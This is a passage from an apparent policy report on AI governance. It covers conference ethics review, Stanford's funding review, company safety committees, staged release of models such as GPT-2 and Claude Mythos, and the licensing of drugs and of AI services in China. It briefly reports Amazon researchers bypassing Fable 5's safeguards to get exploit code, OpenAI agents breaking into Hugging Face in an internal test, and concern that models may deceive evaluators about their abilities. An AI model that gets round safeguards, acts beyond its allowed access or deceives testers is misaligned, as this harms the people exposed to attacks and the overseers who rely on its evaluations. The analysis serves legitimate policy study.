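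In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) studied all 1,898 accepted papers, mainly by counting words. The average statement had 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, including a quarter of those in theory but only 1 percent of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author can promise better cancer screening or warn of mass surveillance without using any word on the list.

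OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and several authors had worked mainly on these questions. OpenAI was already selling access to the model by the time of the conference in December 2020, so a thorough account of the risks evidently did not rule out a quick launch.

Most authors put in far less effort. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, and Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statements. They blame the incentives, since the conference required a statement but set no standard for it. But 16 percent of those surveyed had sought outside help, which suggests that the requirement made some of them think harder.

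Neither study of the statements could show whether writing a statement changed a project, because both covered only accepted papers and would have missed work that authors abandoned or the conference rejected. Nanayakkara and colleagues also noticed that researchers wrote the statements after finishing the research, partly because NeurIPS had announced the rule when many projects were well advanced.

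### Checklists and flags

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. But any discussion of harm now counted toward the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page, authors could use it for something else.

The current checklist also asks whether the research follows the conference's code of ethics "in every respect". *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether research is reproducible, answers yes and justifies this with one sentence saying that the authors have reviewed and followed the code. That may be enough for such a low-risk subject, but a careless author could write the same sentence.

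Flagging remains the stronger part of the process. Ethics reviewers step in once someone flags a paper, and NeurIPS (2024) asked each of them to review up to five papers. NeurIPS rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds. In 2021 it rejected one and accepted several others on condition that they be changed. NeurIPS (2026) notes that authors in past cases of this kind received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

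NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish the review. This protects researchers from a public accusation that may rest on one reviewer's misunderstanding. But if they submit a rejected paper elsewhere, the next reviewers may never learn of the problem.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to papers after reviewers flag ethical concerns. They used another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Of almost 48,000 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared it with the original submission on the point the reviewer had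 raised.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that bears on the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The real changes in the 76 papers included removing information that identified people, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. In the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One researcher told Nishi's team that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

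The 17 percent may understate the influence of ethics review, because it leaves out projects that authors gave up after a flag and papers that they fixed and got accepted the first time. It may also overstate that influence, because some authors would have made the same changes anyway. Some flags were probably mistaken, so authors were right to change nothing in response. Still, the dropped concessions are hard to explain if authors had been persuaded.

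### Stanford's review before the money

Reviewers have a better chance of changing a project that has not started, and funders can require a review at that stage. But funders seldom ask about harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that grant applications tend to ask how research will benefit the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention risks.

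Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to ask about those risks. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, who designed and ran it, describe it as a condition for receiving a grant. The first funder to use it was Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The process has four steps:

1. Researchers attach a short statement to their proposal. It names the main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce them, and how the research design applies those principles.
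2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to support.
3. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statements. It may be satisfied, or it may raise further risks, ask questions and suggest changes.
4. The researchers respond, more than once if necessary. The panel then gives the funder its opinion, and the funder can release the money.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, or 39 percent of the total, but eventually supported every project. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

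The panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 percent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60 percent. The share for bias is more than three times the share Nanayakkara and colleagues found in the NeurIPS statements. This may be partly because panellists notice risks that researchers miss, but the Stanford figures combine the risks raised by panellists and researchers, and the projects also differed.

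One team wanted to build a model to predict how toxic new chemicals are. While writing their statement, the researchers realized that somebody could use the model to design poisons. They promised to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought a tool so attractive to criminals needed stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. An impact statement written after the model was finished would have come too late for most of these steps.

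### What the survey can show

Researchers who say that the review changed their project are probably reporting a real change. The answers also show that researchers found the process tolerable, which matters because NeurIPS dropped its separate statement after one year, partly in response to complaints from authors. But "influenced" could mean that a researcher used a new dataset or only added a paragraph. The people who asked the questions also ran the review, and respondents might apply to the university for money again, so they lost nothing by answering politely. Researchers also cannot know what they would have done without the panel.

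Even a real change in design may not reduce harm. A hospital may still misuse the cancer-screening tool after its makers test it on more groups of patients. To measure the effect on designs, a funder could send a random half of its proposals to the panel and, two years later, ask outsiders to compare the projects without knowing which ones the panel had reviewed. Stanford HAI's counts of risks and examples of changes cannot replace such a comparison.

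The panel also has the most influence before the funder pays. Researchers who later drop a promised safeguard risk little beyond their standing with the next panel. Some ICLR authors dropped their concessions after their papers were rejected, which is a reason to check whether Stanford researchers keep their promises.

### Ethics boards inside companies

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and give advice on subjects such as facial recognition, but they had no power to block anything. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

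The dispute was over who should sit on the council, so it offers little evidence about whether the council's advice would have been good. Google could abolish the council easily because no contract or law required the company to keep it and no product depended on its approval.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has lasted longer and gained power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said the committee can now, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. A separate group of employees assesses each model's risks and advises management, according to OpenAI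 (2025).

When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee. According to the news agency UNB, Kolter said the agreements confirmed its power to delay or block releases. The California agreement also lets him attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see all its safety information, though he is not a board member. These agreements make the committee much harder to abolish than Google's council was.

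But Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power. A veto can go unused because staff who expect a refusal fix a model first, or because the committee never objects, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company will hold back a model, but not that the committee made it do so.

The committee is only partly independent. Altman's departure removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, whereas embedded evaluators would come from outside the company. The committee's power over releases also begins only after training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no release to delay.

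### Does review need a veto?

| | Timing | Reviewers | Power to stop | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | After the research | Experts recruited by the conference | It can refuse the paper but not stop the research | The checklist, and an ethics review if the authors of an accepted paper agree |
| Stanford | Before the grant | Faculty of the same university | The funder withholds the money until the review is complete | Overall figures and selected examples |
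| Google's council | Never began | Eight people chosen by Google | None | The members' names |
| OpenAI's committee | After training, before release | Kolter and three OpenAI directors | It can delay a release | Its members and powers, but not whether it had used them by late 2025 |

Critics argue that review without a veto only documents harm, and research on AI hacking tools supports them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. All identified the people the work might affect, but many neglected measures to protect them. Researchers often warned software makers about ordinary security flaws their agents had found, but did not do the same for AI developers when they found ways around a model's safeguards. The NeurIPS statements and most of the ICLR resubmissions fit the same pattern.

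A veto doesn't guarantee better results, though. IRBs have one, and Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers IRB approval has become a "tick box" exercise to get through before the real work. They propose a second review after the study. Stanford's panel supported every project in its first year and still seems to have changed some of them. It had the advantage of being able to delay something the researchers wanted while their plans were still easy to change. ICLR's reviewers could also affect something that authors wanted, but only after the experiments were over.

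The evidence therefore favours early review that can withhold money or permission over a statement written at the end, although the case for Stanford's version rests mostly on what its participants and organizers say. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences similarly check ethics before the full paper and require authors who resubmit to disclose earlier flags confidentially. Disclosure would stop authors from avoiding a concern by submitting to a different conference.

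These reviews don't affect the companies that build frontier models unless the companies choose to take part. They don't need Stanford's grants of roughly $400,000 per proposal, and they can publish without a conference, as OpenAI did with its own report on GPT-4. Only a review that controls training or release would have similar leverage over them. OpenAI's committee has that power over OpenAI's releases, but if it blocked one, Google and Anthropic could still sell their own models.

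## Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, but developers can usually limit who gets a model or what it can do instead of withholding it entirely. In 2019, OpenAI first released a weaker version of GPT-2. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, and OpenAI blocked the strongest hacking abilities in the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

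### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better Language Models* in February 2019. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a smaller version that month, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

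*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's fears of fake news, emails impersonating real people and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI wanted time between stages to study the risks. It also hoped researchers would build defences and the public would grow more sceptical of what it read.

In the economic model of limited release, a few households receive the finished product. With GPT-2, everyone could download the small version, but its use revealed little about what the large version could do, so OpenAI also gave four academic partners private access under contract.

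Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories generated by three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writings and found that it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

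OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but saw no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. They had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for a principled way to do so. Without one, it is hard to say what finding would have stopped the last stage of the release.

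By then outsiders had already rebuilt the withheld model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling did it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their version predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, and they published it in August 2019. The delay had therefore kept a model this capable from the public for six months instead of nine. The students argued that publication would help defenders, because the best tools for spotting generated text were similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also planned to publish a replica, decided against it after other researchers urged caution, but one other group's release was enough to make such a model public.

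### Which steps a developer can take back

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and users send requests through a website or programming interface. Developers of open-weight models instead let anyone download the weights.

| Who has access | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | GPT-6.1 Astra | Change the model, restrict it or stop using it |
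| Selected organizations | Claude Mythos Preview | Monitor use and end an organization's access |
| The public, with some functions blocked | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | Strengthen the blocks, ban users or switch the model off |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | GPT-2 | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |

The last step of a staged release, publishing the model's weights, is the only one that can't be reversed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone with the weights can remove safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Publishing the weights also has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending data to its maker, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

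All four stages of GPT-2's release were permanent in this way. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse in June 2019, it could have held back the larger versions but not recalled the two it had already published. A developer can also lose control of a model by accident. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

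Withdrawing even a hosted model only prevents further use. An attacker who has already used it to learn how to exploit a flaw keeps that knowledge.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and repair flaws first.

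The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Their task was defensive security work, such as searching their own code for flaws.

Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

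| Critical or high-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and critical or high-severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Nine in ten of the checked findings were real, so false alarms were not the main difficulty. Across all severity levels, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

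Anthropic gave several reasons for the low numbers. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. A head start for defenders is therefore worth more if they have enough people to make the repairs, and some of that work doesn't need a restricted model.

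On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each organization first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release of such a model.

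A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Anthropic may have finished its work on the safeguards that week, or it may have settled for cruder ones than it had wanted. The public version did refuse many harmless requests.

By November, the temporary project had become a permanent vetting system. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists now apply through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

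### GPT-6 Astra and the length of a stage

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra was much faster. On 3 September 2026, it gave the model to organizations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", as Axios reported. GPT-2's staged release had taken nine months, and about two months had passed between the releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

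A few days are enough to notice a technical fault but not to learn much about harm to society. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that research on such harm generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI also had a reason besides safety for starting small. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited release would let the company add computing capacity for "a very large model". A company short of capacity might have released Astra in the same way even if the model had been harmless.

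The limits on what the public can do with Astra matter more than the few days' delay. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and only a small group of trusted testers may use Astra's strongest functions. These restrictions let OpenAI widely sell a model that its *Safety overview* (2026) places at the Critical level for cyberattacks. But the protection lasts only as long as the safeguards hold, because the public is using a model with the dangerous abilities.

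### How Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Fable 5 relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from the model's most dangerous abilities. Before the launch on 9 June, Anthropic's staff, two governments and private firms spent a combined thousands of hours attacking these safeguards.

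Anthropic received a US government export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison kept a log in which Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

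Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

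This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the bypass look minor. The government did not give details of its concern in its letter. A government that learns of a bypass in a new and powerful model may reasonably want to suspend access first and judge the danger afterwards, since the company can later restore access to a hosted model. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, users could still get the same help elsewhere, and the order did little to protect anyone.

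The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one it says it has deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also shows how crude the available power was. The order distinguished users by nationality, although a bypass works for anyone who knows it, and it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had made it for. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

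Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. An agreed scale would make the next order easier to justify or contest, but companies that sell AI models are writing it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law.

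### How much time staging buys

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from the public only until someone releases an unrestricted equivalent. AISI estimated this delay for cyberattacks by identifying which older closed model each new open-weight model could match. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

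With a lag of this length, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warned against such predictions because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance that open models might not match in the usual time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

Tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights in late July, give some support to the slower estimate. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, set the model a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks,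 while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average.

But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes one success less alarming than it sounds. Still, an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success, so the lag can stop being useful before an open model equals the best closed one on average. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

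The 4 to 7 months that staging provided may well be enough for large companies with their own security teams to make the repairs, but too short for many volunteers. By 22 May, about six and a half weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. At that pace, they would need more than ten months to fix all 530, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The pace probably rose as more of the 90-day deadlines approached, and the count excludes unannounced repairs. But users have to install each repair before it protects them.

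### Who gets in first

The case for choosing large partners is that their repairs protect everyone else too. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the code of most of the organizations added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A small group is also easier to supervise. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely.

Critics of private access can point out that the developer decides who receives a valuable tool. Several launch partners, including Google and Amazon, also sell AI models, while a small software firm had to wait without knowing what flaws Mythos Preview might find in its products. The June order added nationality as a selection criterion. When the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June, it approved access for only a set of American organizations.

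Early users may also hesitate to criticize the company that admitted them. GPT-2's partners needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers don't have to fear losing it if they report bad results. Such a board could keep the group small and still include critics and smaller organizations. This would be better than admitting more people, because it would remove the conflict of interest without adding much risk of a leak.

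Careful selection also makes a limited release less informative. In the economic model, such a release is useful because ordinary use shows how harmful a product is, but Glasswing's partners were chosen as the people least likely to cause harm. Their experience shows how useful Mythos is to defenders and gives little evidence of what criminals would do with it.

### Harm before any release

Limits on customer access cannot prevent accidents that start inside the company, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in what The National (2026) calls an internal exercise. A long staged release may add to this danger if staff keep using the strongest version while outsiders see little of it.

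Early access can help if it goes to independent testers, who may discover a dangerous ability before the public can use it. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. But such testers examine a model after training, and their work does not include supervising what the company's own agents do with it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build its successor is closer to a staged release within the company.

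### Sales, rivals and repairs

Staging costs a developer less than a pause because the developer can keep training and sell to approved customers. Anthropic, for example, charges for Mythos 5.2, its second update since Mythos 5 came out in June. In the two-firm example, staging would raise a careful firm's earnings, but it would still earn more by moving fast if customers preferred a rival's unrestricted model.

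Rivals do not have to stage their own releases. In April, AISI found jumps in hacking ability in both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that were among the largest it had observed, so Anthropic could not have kept such abilities scarce by itself. The June order bound only Anthropic. Publishers of open weights can ignore another developer's restrictions and its reasons for them.

The repairs outlast the restrictions because a flaw stays closed once users have installed the fix, even when an unrestricted model arrives. But new software brings new flaws, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need the most advanced tools to keep up. By early June, it had given access to about 200 organizations.

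## Licensing: drug approval, China's registration of AI services and Western law

Developers choose whether and how to stage a release, but under a licensing rule they cannot release a product until an authority permits it. Drug companies in the United States have worked under such a rule since 1938, and companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have done so since 2023. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier models, but these laws do not require permission before release.

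### No sales before approval

A firm that needs a licence earns nothing from its product until it has satisfied the regulator, so it pays for the evidence itself and has a reason to build something that will be approved. The firm's own beliefs about the danger matter much less than under liability, where an optimistic developer released its system anyway.

The two-firm example shows roughly how accurate the regulator has to be. Suppose the rival is careful and already has its approval. The firm would earn 10 from care and 15 from speed, but nothing if the regulator refuses its application. If the regulator approves every careful application and 60 percent of fast ones, speed is worth 9 on average and care is worth 10, so the firm chooses care. The regulator can therefore make quite a few mistakes and still change the firm's choice. But if it approves 90 percent of careful applications and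 70 percent of fast ones, care is worth 9 and speed 10.5, so the firm races. The effect of the threat of refusal depends on how well the regulator's tests distinguish careful applications from fast ones.

### How a drug wins approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, fragrance and appearance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though they could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days. Since 1962, companies have also had to prove that a drug works and wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

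The process now runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests the drug on cells and animals and submits a plan for human trials, which the FDA can stop.
2. In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
3. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works.
4. In Phase 3, usually 300 to 3,000 patients take part, and researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
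5. The company submits all its results, and FDA experts spend six to ten months deciding.
6. After approval, the FDA watches for side effects and can order warnings or withdraw its approval.

Only about one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market, and the company bears the cost of the failures.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when evidence is thin. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, by repeatedly finding the company's evidence inadequate. She did not have to show that it caused birth defects, which nobody knew when she first refused it. The drug harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide and, by the count in *Certified Safe*, 17 in the United States. The company had given samples to American doctors before approval, so even a strict rule on sales did not prevent all the harm.

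### Delay, innovation and safety

Economists have argued for half a century about how much harm this system does. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients lost more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics answered that the decline had begun before the law, that other countries also saw fewer new drugs, and that some of the lost drugs would not have worked. The law probably explains only part of the fall.

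Quicker decisions seem to have helped patients. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

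These findings suggest that much of the harm came from slow reviews rather than the demand for proof, so a regulator with enough staff could reduce it. Delaying a useful drug simply harms the patients who need it, but delaying a frontier model gives safety researchers more time as well as holding back the model's benefits.

### What is the product, and what would count as passing?

A drug company gets approval for one molecule, at stated doses, for a stated disease, and every pill should be the same. An AI developer keeps changing its product by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or adjusting its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different protections. A licence for the underlying model would cover the dangerous version as well as the public one, but licensing each version that customers use might require an application for every new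 classifier.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, calls for reassessing a model's risk after a "substantial modification", such as publishing its weights or adding a feature that lets customers retrain it, and leaves the detailed criteria to officials. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose that developers regularly repeat a lighter risk assessment of released models, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding ways to make them more capable.

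Deciding when a model has passed is even harder. Researchers in a Phase 3 trial fix an end point in advance, such as survival after two years, and compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Evaluators cannot randomly assign a model to actual would-be bioterrorists, so they use substitutes, such as difficult questions about viruses or attacks on simulated networks. Drug regulators also use substitutes, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, but they can later check them against actual strokes, whereas evaluators cannot check theirs against a catastrophe that has never happened.

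Drug trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of patients. That would mean 20,000 cases among 20 million people taking the drug. Dangerous users of a frontier model may be even rarer. Unlike a pill, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model can deceive them about its abilities.

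*Certified Safe* takes its scheme mainly from aircraft certification, which fits better. Engineers load a wing far beyond normal use and fly prototypes in extreme conditions, rather than waiting to see how many planes crash. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a computing threshold. It would have to estimate the model's abilities and show that it could protect the weights from theft. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that particular model, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed them all, and then only on stated conditions.

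This replaces one vague end point with many specific ones, but somebody has to write a complete list. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties, along with designing reliable experiments and detecting firms that use an unapproved model internally. Aircraft engineers know most of the ways a plane can fail because so many planes have failed. Frontier AI has a much shorter record of failures, which grows more slowly than the models change.

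### How China registers AI services

China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to register a service before offering it to the public in mainland China if the service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The company carries out a security assessment, or hires another firm to do so, and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials then test the service with their own questions before the national CAC completes the registration.

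The technical standard for the assessment, first published in February 2024, is unusually concrete. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Assessors also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable.

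Companies that build an application on a registered model follow a simpler procedure with the local office. According to 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a Chinese report of the regulator's notice, they must display the model's name and registration number where users can see them. The rules exempt research and internal company use that does not serve the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size without registering it.

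第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that the number of registered services rose from 988 at the end of June 2026 to 1,112 at the end of August. By the end of October it had reached 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures are not the number of models or companies. The CAC completed 133 registrations in September and October, more than two a day, which leaves little time for the kind of examination that takes the FDA six to ten months.

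The official notices count only completed registrations, not applications, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them. Some firms do fail at first. In 2024, an employee of a Hangzhou developer told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and passed the second after months of guessing and adjusting. Even an unannounced refusal can hurt a firm by delaying its launch. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

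Foreign companies also face delays in launching AI services in China. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports that Apple's AI features completed registration on 8 July 2026, more than a year and a half after their American launch, and that Chinese customers were still waiting for them in October. Apple was also arranging to use Alibaba's models, so registration does not explain the whole delay.

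Chinese officials ran a national campaign in 2025 that targeted unregistered models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* finds that local penalties were mostly for missing registrations and unsafe content. By June 2025, platforms directed by Shanghai's regulator had taken more than 2,700 offending AI agents offline. That month, the regulator also summoned the company behind a chatbot app whose characters had produced vulgar conversations.

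### Content or catastrophe?

China's tests are mostly about what a chatbot says. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations, but not a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The passing mark suggests the same priority, since a service can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions. A censor may tolerate a 10 percent failure rate because each bad answer does limited damage, but that rate would be far too high if the bad answers were instructions for spreading a plague.

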